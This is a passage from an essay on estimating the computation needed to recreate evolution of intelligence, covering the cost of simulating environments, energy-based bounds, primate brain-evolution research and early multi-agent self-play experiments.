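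How much of the same budget each animal gets depends on how many need a detailed world. If only 10¹⁰ large animals need one, each gets 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough to run hundreds of copies of Minecraft. If all 10²¹ worms need one, each gets 4,000 FLOP/s, less than half of what its brain uses.

Suppose the budget is not fixed, and a good enough world takes 10¹¹ FLOP/s for each animal in it, a fifth of the computing power of a computer that runs Minecraft. The totals below use Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds and, for insects, the population that Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

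| Animals that get a detailed world | Number alive | Cost of their worlds (FLOP/s) | Total over 10¹⁶ seconds (FLOP) | Compared with the brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ | 10³⁷ | One ten-thousandth |
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁶ | 100,000 times |
| Nematodes | 10²¹ | 10³² | 10⁴⁸ | 10 million times |

The total stays at 10⁴¹ if only large animals have detailed surroundings, but rises to about 10⁴⁸ if every worm does too. Simulating the world takes more computation than simulating the brains once more than 10¹⁴ animals have such surroundings. The birds and mammals alive today fall well below that threshold, probably numbering in the hundreds of billions, but the insects exceed it. So whether Cotra was right to ignore the environment depends mostly on which organisms need a detailed one.

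The reader who proposed the budget didn't think the worms mattered much, and the way worms live mostly supports this. A nematode's environment doesn't need graphics, because the worm finds its way largely by touch, temperature and the concentration of chemicals. A simulation can look up quite a few concentrations with 4,000 operations a second. Many worms can also share the same simulated soil, since 10²¹ nematodes spread evenly over the planet come to two million per square metre.

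The mud itself is more of a problem, and how much more depends on how finely a programmer divides it. If she tracks one dissolved chemical through the top ten centimetres using cells one millimetre wide, a square metre contains 100 million cells. Chemicals diffuse so slowly over a millimetre that one update every hundred seconds is enough. At ten operations per update, this takes 10⁷ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of the 8 × 10⁹ available. But many nematodes are a millimetre long or less, so she may want cells a tenth as wide. That requires a thousand times as many cells, each updated a hundred times as often because a chemical crosses a smaller cell sooner. The total rises to 10¹² FLOP/s per square metre. Simulating just this one chemical over the whole Earth and the whole of evolution would take 5 × 10⁴² FLOP, fifty times as much computation as all the brains.

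Making the grid ten times finer turned a negligible part of the project's computation into the largest part. A sensible programmer would avoid this computation by giving the worms a rule for where food smells strongest, but she could do so only because she already knew what mattered to worms.

A computing budget for large animals goes further, but it is easy to overestimate how much that helps. Graphics cards are good at drawing a convincing tree, but drawing one doesn't determine what happens when an ape snaps off a branch and sharpens it. Minecraft uses blocks a metre wide and a fixed list of things to make from them. A world like that might be enough to produce general intelligence. The reader's arithmetic shows that there is room for a much more detailed world, but not that the added detail would be sufficient.

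### Cells, memory and time

Another reply to Sempere's post was that things move between the 10-metre cells. A deer that crosses a boundary has to disappear from one computer and appear in the next in the same state, and rivers, smoke and sound cross boundaries all the time. A hawk looking down on one square kilometre sees 10,000 cells at once. Each computer would therefore spend some of its capacity exchanging information with others. Dividing the world into closed rooms would avoid this, but then animals couldn't migrate and storms couldn't arrive from elsewhere.

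The reader also suggested saving computation by simulating in detail only the places where creatures are. That makes it harder to keep the world consistent. If an ape strips a fig tree and comes back later, the tree should still be bare, or fruiting again if enough time has passed. The program can store every change, which takes memory, or work out what happened in the meantime when the ape returns, which takes computation. Either is easy for one tree, but for a whole landscape, where fires spread and other animals come and go, working out what happened may take nearly as much computation as simulating it.

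The simulation would also be hard to run in parallel. Splitting the work among more computers doesn't change the total number of FLOP, but animals that act on one another can't all be simulated independently. Getting through 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution in a year would mean running the world about 300 million times faster than real time. If the animals act ten times a second, each step can last only a third of a nanosecond, in which light travels ten centimetres. Machines simulating neighbouring patches of forest would have to be almost touching to exchange signals fast enough. The reader conceded that a full run would take dozens of years even with enough computing power and didn't think this mattered for a thought experiment, though it matters more to anyone estimating a date from the 10⁴¹ FLOP figure.

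### Estimates from hardware, atoms and sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt collected several attempts to include the rest of nature in the total. They extended Sempere's two examples of simulated worlds, reviewed one estimate by the blogger Meandering Moose and another by the researcher Ege Erdil, and added two estimates of their own.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
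| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | All animal nervous systems | Bodies, plants, microbes and the physical world |
| Minecraft hardware | 5 × 10²⁷ | One gaming computer running for 10¹⁶ seconds | Everything beyond one small game world |
| Atmosphere hardware | 4 × 10²⁹ | One supercomputer simulating weather for 10¹⁶ seconds | Land, sea, living things and any detail finer than the weather grid |
| Molecular simulation (Meandering Moose) | 10⁶⁰ | Every atom, at 1 FLOP/s each | Most of the work of simulating an atom |
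| Energy, physical limit (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | Computation that nature could have done with the Earth's energy | The extra cost of imitating nature on a computer |
| Energy, human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | The same energy, at the efficiency of a human body | The same |
| Energy, human brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | The same energy, at the efficiency of a human brain | The same |

Adding either hardware figure to 10⁴¹ would make no real difference. But the Minecraft figure covers only one small world with a player or two in it, and evolution would need room for a great many animals. Giving each large animal its own copy of that world multiplies the figure by 10¹⁰, to 5 × 10³⁷, which is still small compared with 10⁴¹. Giving each worm a copy raises it to 5 × 10⁴⁸, which is far larger.

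The atmosphere figure is too high for what it describes. The computer, Japan's Earth Simulator, needed about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and 25 minutes to simulate a day of weather, so it ran nearly sixty times faster than real time. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledged, it could simulate a billion years in less than a billion years. Correcting for this, and for the machine never reaching its theoretical top speed, lowers the estimate to roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as for Minecraft. Even Sempere's £1.2 billion weather computer, running at full speed for 10¹⁶ seconds, would do only 6 × 10³² FLOP. Simulating global weather is evidently feasible, but the cells in a global weather model are kilometres wide, large enough for an animal to spend its whole life inside one.

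Meandering Moose went to the opposite extreme. Natural selection acts on changes in DNA, which is a molecule, so a true upper bound should cover the simulation of molecules. The calculation takes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover all other life and the environment, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. The result is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The original post gives 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt took for a typing error.)

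Even that is too low for a real molecular simulation. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that programs usually simulate them in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. One simulated second therefore takes about 10¹⁵ steps, and even a single operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10⁷⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt added that the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms, because atoms affect one another. But the factor of a million is arbitrary, and the atoms in an ape's toenails probably contributed little to its intelligence. The estimate shows that a faithful copy of nature is infeasible, which Christiano, Shulman and Bostrom had already granted.

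### Counting sunlight

Erdil treated the Earth as a computer with a known power supply and asked how much computation it could have done, which avoids the question of how detailed the simulation must be. The conversion from power to computation has six steps.

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, nearly all of it from the Sun.
2. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, it is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a year's energy could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits.
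3. One FLOP probably took nature between 100 and 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude.
4. Real physical systems don't work at the theoretical limit, which removes four or five more.
5. Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which removes two or three.
6. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3, which removes two.

The corrections add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Taking all the low corrections would give a billion-year total of 10⁴⁶, and taking all the high ones would give 10⁴³.

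Ahuja and Schmidt liked this approach because physicists know the amount of sunlight the Earth receives much more accurately than anyone knows the number of worms there were. They replaced the Landauer step with measured efficiencies. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a human brain or whole body uses per FLOP. A human brain or body probably does more computation per joule than the Earth's sunlit surface does on average, so the result should be an upper bound.

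Ahuja and Schmidt's published figures are hard to reproduce. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10³³ joules, which at that rate would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times their upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰. A single year of sunlight gives 2 × 10³⁸, within a factor of three of their central estimate of 9 × 10³⁷, so they may have used one year of sunlight instead of a billion. When they posted a summary online, they warned that it was a draft and might not be fully fact-checked. Until someone explains the discrepancy, their conclusion that the ceiling should be slightly lower than Cotra's 10⁴¹ deserves little weight.

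Even a correct energy estimate would only put an upper limit on how much computing nature can have done, and Sempere wanted to know how much a simulator would have to do. A program that imitates a stream has to perform millions of operations for every litre, although the stream itself runs downhill without computing anything. Ahuja and Schmidt saw this difficulty and said that imitating a process might take more energy than the process itself.

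Present-day chips widen the gap. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts the theoretical minimum for a standard 32-bit FLOP at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the consumption of the latest graphics chips at about 10⁻¹¹, a hundred million times more. At that rate, Erdil's 10⁴⁵ FLOP would take 10³⁴ joules, over twice the energy the Earth has received from the Sun in a billion years. Santa Fe Institute's *thermodynamics computation* concludes that today's biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers.

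### The search for the least detailed world

Sempere had proposed a better way to settle the matter, which was to work out the least detailed world in which natural selection could still be expected to produce intelligence, and then calculate how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to do this but gave up.

They spent about five hours looking at how much computation current simulators use. Simulating evolution would involve far more interacting things than any existing simulator handles, and they couldn't tell how the computation required would grow with the number of interactions. They spent another fifteen hours on how much detail the simulation would need, but couldn't determine which details were necessary.

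One idea was to simulate only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out microbes, which have greatly influenced human evolution. Another was to simulate a limited region under a dome, but the weather inside a dome depends on what happens outside it. A smaller planet would avoid that problem, but it would have fewer habitats and fewer animals, and so fewer mutations for selection to work on. Frequent climate changes might make up for the missing habitats, though nobody knows how frequent or severe they should be. Another idea was to skip the long stretches in which little happened, but that requires knowing when the important steps took place.

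Failing to solve the problem in twenty hours is weak evidence that it can't be solved. Their main reason for stopping is more interesting. The evolution anchor is persuasive because evolution produced intelligence with the animals and surroundings it had. A smaller, simpler world with fewer animals may well take little computation to simulate, but we would only be guessing that it was enough to produce intelligence. Anyone who uses the anchor as an upper bound therefore has to choose between a copy of nature, which would surely be detailed enough but which no one could run, and a simpler world that someone could run but that might never produce general intelligence.

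Nobody believes that every molecule mattered, so leaving most of them out barely weakens the argument, but leaving out fire or hands weakens it much more. We have no way to tell which of the many things in between can be safely omitted. Jennifer Lin, whose review had raised the problem of simulating the world, expected that virtual reality was advanced enough to keep the problem from holding up progress, but she thought that running the world could take a significant share of the total computation. She didn't say how large a share, and no one since seems to have found a good way to estimate it.

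### Shortcuts

Several considerations lower the total. Cotra noted that the number of animals in nature depends on how many the land and sea can feed. Nobody chose that number to limit computation, so it is probably far larger than evolution needed. Natural selection is also very noisy. An animal with a slightly better brain can still die in a flood before it breeds, so a small advantage may take a great many animals and generations to show. A designer could test the same brain repeatedly on the abilities she wanted, but she would have to know which abilities to test, which is Ngo's worry again. The reader who proposed the planetary budget guessed that such reductions might come to six orders of magnitude.

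These shortcuts mostly reduce the compute needed for brains, and don't automatically reduce the compute needed for the world. Suppose a developer skips the worms and starts with apes that have good hands. She simulates a million of them for two million years, and generously gives each one the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of a modern human brain. Their brains take 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, less than a millionth of Cotra's figure. But if she keeps the reader's planet, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s across its whole surface, the world takes over 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP for the same period, or 4,000 times as much as the brains. To reduce this, she has to simulate only the places where the apes are. If each ape has a hectare of detailed surroundings (a hundred cells at 10¹² FLOP/s each), the world takes a tenth as much compute as the brains. This works only if she can keep track of what happens outside those hectares, which is the consistency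 problem described above.

Improvements in software may have the same lopsided effect. Cotra expected training to need less computation as algorithms improved. According to Epoch AI, she relied heavily on a study of image recognition, where efficiency rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2018. Another participant in the discussion of Sempere's post pointed out that there is no particular reason to expect programs that simulate soil or water to improve at the same rate. If they improve more slowly, the environment will take up a growing share of the computation, even if that share starts out small.

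### The luck objection

Evolution's success on Earth may also have been a fluke, and we couldn't tell because of the observation selection effect that worried Shulman and Bostrom. If only one suitable planet in a million produces an intelligent species, a single rerun of evolution with the same 10⁴¹ FLOP would have a one-in-a-million chance of success.

The natural correction is to multiply the compute estimate by the number of planets it takes to get one success. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, life has to pass through about six "hard steps", each very unlikely to happen in the time available, before it can produce a civilisation that spreads through space. In his median case, one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds. Multiplying by 10²⁰ would raise the evolution anchor to 10⁶¹ FLOP, which is too high to be a useful ceiling.

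Ahuja and Schmidt recount that Erdil arrived at a much smaller correction, of six orders of magnitude at most. He combined Hanson's model with a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that doing many separate runs and picking the best is much less useful than doing one run many times longer. A longer run helps more because the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, as long as success is unlikely. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, and running for about 2,000 times as long, a little over three orders of magnitude, makes it 10²⁰ times as likely. With three steps, the same gain in likelihood takes between six and seven orders of magnitude more time, so the correction is larger when the steps are fewer and each is less likely.

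A simulated planet can take advantage of this because it can stay habitable indefinitely, whereas a real planet's star eventually makes it uninhabitable. But the saving comes from a single long run in which each stage builds on the last, and adding machines speeds up that kind of computation the least.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model the hard steps are evenly spaced on average, which would put the latest one about 300 million years ago. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the past 10 million years, after our ancestors parted from those of gorillas, then none of it was a hard step. This argument depends on Hanson's model and on a strong assumption about the past 10 million years, which leaves out the basic workings of learning and memory that our ancestors shared with fish. Still, the correction should cover only the steps that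 a simulation has to repeat. If the lucky events were the origin of life or of complex cells, a simulation that starts with working neurons does not have to repeat them. Christiano's observation that octopuses and birds became intelligent separately also suggests that the earlier stages of animal intelligence needed no great luck.

If a developer has to allow for bad luck, they will need more compute for the environment as well as the brains, because the world must be simulated for the whole of a longer run. An allowance of six orders of magnitude raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP, and raises the version with a detailed world for every worm from 10⁴⁸ to 10⁵⁴.

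## What animal evolution shows about social and physical pressures

To estimate how much computation a simulated world needs, we have to know which parts of the real world mattered for the evolution of intelligence. Christiano's first premise was that almost all of the complexity came from other organisms. Since the 1970s, biologists have debated a similar claim in trying to explain why primates, and especially humans, have such large brains. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017), the anthropologist Alex DeCasien reports that a mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 grams and a human's 1,300 to 1,400 grams.

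Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. A crow has a much smaller brain than a sheep but is better at solving problems. Most of the evidence is still about size, because fossil skulls preserve very little else about the brain. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind point out in *Whatever you want* (2019) that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primate species, because larger bodies need larger brains to run them. Biologists disagree about what explains the rest.

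### The social brain

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that the hardest problems in a primate's life come from dealing with other primates. Outdoing a rival is harder than opening a nut because the rival reacts, remembers and can mislead. If cleverness helps an ape outdo its companions, the next generation will be cleverer, which makes the problem harder still.

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested this idea, now known as the social brain hypothesis, by comparing typical group size with neocortex ratio in 38 genera of primates. The neocortex ratio is the size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain, important for learning and memory) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Primates in larger groups had relatively larger neocortices, while the share of fruit in the diet made no visible difference. Group size is a rough measure of social complexity, because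 animals in larger groups have more relationships to keep track of. A group of five contains ten pairs of animals, and a group of fifty contains 1,225. Extending the trend to the human neocortex gave a natural group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number.

In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) list later studies in which group size correlates with the volume of the whole brain, the neocortex and the frontal lobe. They also complain that other researchers often test the wrong hypothesis. In their strict version of the hypothesis, a species solves an ecological problem, such as predators, by living in a group that holds together, and holding the group together requires a large brain. The pressure therefore comes from outside the group, and social skill is the means of dealing with it.

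### Fruit, leaves and the choice of data

DeCasien noticed that two studies of primate mating systems contradicted each other. Monogamous species had the largest brains for their body size in one study, while species living in groups with several adult males and several females did in the other. Researchers had presented both results as support for the social brain hypothesis.

She and her colleagues then gathered data on 144 species, when most earlier studies had used between 20 and 45. They also corrected for shared ancestry, because closely related species may be similar through inheritance and so aren't independent cases. Fruit-eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters, and neither mating system nor group size explained the differences. Finding and eating fruit may take more memory and skill than eating leaves, because fruit ripens in patches at different times and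 often has a protective skin. But fruit also contains more energy, so the correlation could instead mean that a fruit diet supported a large brain that evolved for some other reason.

Wartel and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the researcher's choices. When they kept DeCasien's brain measurements but pooled data on diet and the other factors from several sources, the effect of fruit was no longer statistically significant. Group size became significant when they used a different set of brain measurements with her other data. Dunbar's number fell from 150 to 22 after they added data and corrected for shared ancestry between species, and the 95% prediction interval ran from a millionth of a person to 310 million people.

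They also took 40 species for which they had full data and tried all 63 combinations of six possible explanations, including group size, lifespan and fruit. Each explanation appeared in 32 of the combinations. The results depended heavily on which part of the brain they were trying to explain:

| Explanation | Significant for the whole brain | Significant for the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
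| Fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

So the two camps may have disagreed partly because they measured different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) found a similar split across 44 published analyses, with social behaviour tracking neocortex size and diet tracking brain size relative to the body. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because most studies of primate brains have used the same classic set of measurements. Wartel and colleagues concluded that the data don't favour any of the explanations they examined. Forty species are too few to separate six factors that tend to vary together.

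*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), a larger analysis covering 128 species, supports both dietary and social explanations of brain size. Its method allows for species still adapting to a recent change of diet or social life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. But the details fit neither explanation very well. Brains seem to have shrunk in species that took to eating leaves, perhaps because a large gut competes with the brain for energy, so the diet effect may have little to do with how hard fruit is to find. More complex mating systems were associated with larger brains, as the social brain hypothesis predicts, but doubling the group size reduced brain size by 2.7% over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, a small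 effect that came entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

All of these studies are correlational, and adding more species won't change that. If large-brained primates live in large groups, the groups may have favoured large brains, or large brains may have made large groups possible. The causes of brain growth in monkeys may also differ from those that tripled brain size in the human lineage, an increase that happened only once.

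### Modelling the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to identify causes with a mathematical model. Each simulated individual is female and, as she grows, divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which help her obtain more energy through four kinds of challenge. She can face nature alone (an ecological challenge) or with a partner (a cooperative one), compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. The model's figures for how much energy brain tissue uses come from measurements of real people. Selection determines how much energy goes to each tissue at each age. They ran the model with the full range of mixtures of the four challenges and looked for the mixture that best reproduced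 the brain and body of an adult woman.

The mixture that best matches humans is 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. These percentages describe how the simulated people get their energy, not how much each challenge contributes to brain size. In the runs that match humans, only the ecological challenges enlarge the brain. Cooperation shrinks it, because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and save the energy of learning them herself. With 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges, the model produces the slightly larger brain of a Neanderthal.

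Competition between groups, combined with a good deal of cooperation, started arms races in brain size, but these didn't produce stable, large brains. If both sides grow larger brains, neither gains an advantage and both have to feed the extra tissue. In some runs brain size rose and fell in cycles, and in others it collapsed because competitors had made energy so hard to get that an individual did better by breeding early and growing little brain tissue. Under some settings, competition between individuals produced brains larger than ours, but in smaller bodies. These results depend on brain tissue needing a lot of energy, so they apply less to a simulation in which thinking uses none of a creature's energy.

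*Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), a commentary published with the paper, explains why ecological challenges do better. A rival's skill rises along with one's own, but an ecological challenge "doesn't evolve", so a cleverer forager keeps the whole benefit. Ecological challenges stay fixed in the model, but in nature antelope become faster and nuts evolve harder shells. A model in which the food supply also evolved defences might produce a different result.

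*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) revised the model to follow the simulated population step by step instead of calculating only its end point. The population started with brains and bodies the size of an australopithecine's (an early relative of humans with a brain slightly larger than a chimpanzee's). It reached human size when individuals faced hard ecological challenges and kept benefiting from new skills after they had already learned a lot. Selection favoured a larger number of mature egg follicles and never directly favoured larger brains. Brains evolved to be larger because, under those conditions, the mutations that increased the number of follicles also tended to enlarge the brain.

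This result follows from how the model works and is not a discovery about human evolution. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that everyone in the model has the same chance of surviving at every age, and that fertility depends directly only on the number of follicles, so selection has nothing else to act on. The survival assumption also means that being clever can't help anyone escape a predator. Social life in the model is simple too. Individuals interact with others of their own age, reproduce without mates, and have no long-term relationships. The model is therefore good evidence that simple contests over food would not have produced our brains, but much weaker evidence about gossip, courtship or long-term alliances.

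The model matches some fossils better than others. The path to *Homo sapiens* looks roughly right, but Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis*, one of the first members of our genus, swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. Researchers estimated 12 of the model's 26 parameters from data and adjusted five by hand until the simulated people grew at about the right rate. They set the three that determine the mixture of challenges by searching for the best match to adult brains and bodies. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles knew of no data to check that mixture against, and called the model's answer "relatively uncertain" because it comes from a single model. They want researchers to build many rival models and keep the ones that best match how brains grew, both over evolution and from birth to adulthood.

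### Learning what others know

In the model, a human-sized brain evolved only when young people kept benefiting from learning more skills. A child working alone soon runs out of easy discoveries, but one who can draw on a whole community's knowledge has much more to learn. González-Forero therefore suggests that the continued benefit came from cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last. The model doesn't include teaching or imitation, so this is an interpretation of one of its settings.

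This agrees with *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which proposes on other grounds that brains grew because they store and manage useful information, much of which animals get from one another. Larger brains can hold more of this information, and larger groups have more of it to offer. In a few species, perhaps only ours, shared knowledge then grows faster than any individual could add to it, which favors even larger brains. This would explain why brain size and group size increase together without treating companions mainly as rivals, since a young ape can also learn from them, for example where to find water.

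Cumulative culture may have begun too late to explain the whole expansion of the human brain. Studies of stone tools suggest that it began in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 800,000 to 130,000 years ago, when people also came to use fire and work wood regularly. By then *Homo erectus* already had a brain of about a kilogram. Simpler social learning could have mattered earlier, since chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching one another, but such learning leaves few traces.

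Culture also connects the two possible sources of richness in simulated worlds, other agents and the physical environment. A child learns to knap flint from another person, but the skill is useful only because of how flint breaks.

### Clever loners and simple crowds

Some animals have one of the proposed causes without the others, and octopuses are the best-known example. A common octopus has around half a billion neurons, more than twice as many as a rat, and can learn to open jars and find its way through mazes. Yet most species live largely alone. A female usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young learn nothing from her, and few octopuses live longer than a year or two. A common explanation for their intelligence is that their ancestors lost their shells. This left octopuses soft and exposed to many predators, so they have to hide, change colour and improvise. They also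 hunt many kinds of prey, such as crabs and clams, which need different handling. Social life evidently isn't necessary for this much intelligence. But octopuses fit Christiano's premise quite well, because nearly all the pressures in this explanation come from other animals.

Carnivores show a similar pattern. Bears and most of the weasel family are largely solitary, but both groups have relatively large brains. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no overall link between sociality and brain size, although more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum. *Why big brains?*, a statistical comparison of primates and carnivores, linked brain size to both diet and sociality in primates, but only to ecological factors in carnivores.

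At the other extreme, some highly social animals have small brains. A honeybee has about a million neurons and lives among tens of thousands of other bees. Comparing bees with bears doesn't prove much because they differ in nearly everything. African mole-rats make a much fairer test, since they all live underground in similar ways but range from solitary species to ones whose colonies consist mostly of helpers that don't breed. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports that the solitary species have more neurons in the forebrain, and that the neocortex ratio falls as groups get larger. The solitary species are also bigger, which accounts for some of this. González-Forero and Gardner cite the naked mole-rat, the most cooperative of the family and the one with the smallest relative brain, as an example of individuals that manage with smaller brains by relying on one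 another.

The mole-rat study suggests that living in groups selects for larger brains only where individuals scheme against each other. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with a model in which rivalry does not produce large human brains.

Even where social life improves cognition, the benefit may be narrow. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species on one social and one nonsocial task. Species that live in larger groups did better only on the social task. Six species is a small sample, and two tasks measure only a small part of lemur cognition. Still, this is one of the few studies here that measured what animals can do, and its result is some evidence against the idea that skill at dealing with others turns into general problem-solving.

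### Predators and landscapes

Predators and prey have been in an evolutionary arms race for over 500 million years, but many of the resulting adaptations require little intelligence. Bats find moths by sonar, and many moths have evolved ears that detect the calls. In some species each ear has only two sensory cells, which is enough to trigger reflexes that turn the moth away from a distant bat and make it dive from a close one. Some tiger moths respond with clicks that jam the sonar.

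In other cases a larger brain does help. Biologists can run breeding experiments on small fish, which provide evidence about cause and effect that is missing for humans. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues, whose experiments González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite, bred guppies for larger or smaller brains and kept them with a predator. Larger-brained females survived better than smaller-brained ones, but brain size made no difference among males, possibly because their bright colours make them easy to spot.

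Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver studied when planning ahead helps prey survive. In simulations published in 2020, an animal had to cross a space containing obstacles and reach safety while a predator hunted it. Sometimes the animal imagined several possible futures before each move, and sometimes it acted from habit. Planning gave little advantage when the animal could see only a short way, as fish usually can in water. When it could see far, as animals can on land, planning helped most in a patchy landscape like a savannah, where open ground separates clumps of cover. Such a landscape offers several routes, some of which keep the prey out of sight. In the open, the prey has nowhere to hide, so its choice of route makes little difference. In dense cover, neither animal sees the other until it is too late to plan.

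The pressure to plan required both the predator and the landscape, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage came from each. The same may be true of much of the complexity that Christiano assigned to organisms. But the physical side of this world was only an arrangement of obstacles. Their spacing mattered, and simulating it takes almost no computation.

### What biologists mean by "ecological"

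Biologists use "social" for pressures from other members of the same species and "ecological" for pressures from everything else an animal has to deal with, alive or not. Christiano instead separates organisms of any kind from the physical world, so evidence for ecological pressures is not necessarily evidence against him.

| Problem | Biologists' label | Christiano's division |
|---|---|---|
| Outwitting a rival for a mate | Social | Organism |
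| Learning a technique from one's mother | Social or cultural | Organism, though the technique may concern physical things |
| Escaping a leopard | Ecological | Organism |
| Remembering when a fig tree fruits | Ecological | Organism without a brain |
| Cracking a nut with a stone | Ecological | Both |
| Getting through a cold night | Ecological | Physical world |

Most of the ecological pressures in these studies are about food, and nearly all food is or was alive. Even if the model's 60% were exactly right, we couldn't use it to work out how much of the difficulty came from living things, because the model treats nature as a single opponent with a fixed level of difficulty. None of the primate studies separated living from nonliving sources of difficulty either. Separating them could be very hard, since a fig tree is a problem for a monkey partly because of seasons and distance.

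Climate is about as close as biologists can get to a purely physical pressure. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) matched fossils from the past million years with reconstructions of the climate where each individual lived. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, but brain size was associated with other variables. Even a clear link between climate and brain size would be ambiguous, because rainfall affects people mostly through the plants and animals they eat.

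Most of this evidence is therefore compatible with Christiano's first premise in the broad form he gave it. It fits less well with the narrower idea that a mind can get what it needs from others of its own kind. If our ancestors' brains grew mainly because food was hard to find and prepare, a simulation containing only near copies of one agent would lack much of what drove that growth, and a developer would have to add the prey and the food plants.

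## Experiments with competing agents in simple worlds

Programmers can put learning agents in a simple, fixed world, let them compete, and then see what they have learned and whether it is useful anywhere else. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, an experiment biologists can't run, which is to keep an animal's surroundings fixed for a million years while its rivals improve.

### How rivals set each other problems

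In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues used a one-player version of Go to illustrate how another agent can make a simple world richer. The player puts black stones on the usual 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place them all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, and the same board now holds a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

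The learning process goes roughly like this:

1. Agent A finds a strategy that beats whatever agent B is doing.
2. B's old strategy now earns less than it did, although nothing in the physical world has changed. Leibo and colleagues call this change a challenge.
3. B looks for a better strategy by ordinary trial and error. It also has to learn how to carry the strategy out, by putting together basic actions such as steps and turns.
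4. B's new strategy is a challenge for A, and the process repeats.

The resulting sequence of challenges is the autocurriculum. If the agents are copies of each other, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the problems are neither hopeless nor trivial. An agent that has found a fairly good strategy normally has to try worse ones before it finds a better one. Here the opponent makes the fairly good strategy less effective, so the agent has to look for another just to keep its score up. In Ngo's landscape, where training can get stuck in the nearest valley, the opponent keeps changing the shape of the ground.

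Leibo and colleagues hoped this would spare researchers from designing one environment after another, but they warned that new challenges were not guaranteed to keep appearing.

### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

Two years earlier, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had made the bolder claim that although a capable agent normally needs a complex training environment, self-play can produce behaviours "far more complex than the environment itself".

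The researchers tested this with four two-player games in a three-dimensional physics simulator. In one, the players start face to face and race to goals behind each other. In the others, a blocker tries to stop a runner, two wrestlers try to knock each other over or out of a ring, and a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. The players have either a four-legged body with 8 powered joints or a humanoid one with 17. A winner gets 1,000 points and a loser usually loses 1,000. An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it would almost never win by accident. The researchers therefore also gave points for simpler things, such as walking forward or staying upright, and gradually phased them out over the first 10–15% of training.

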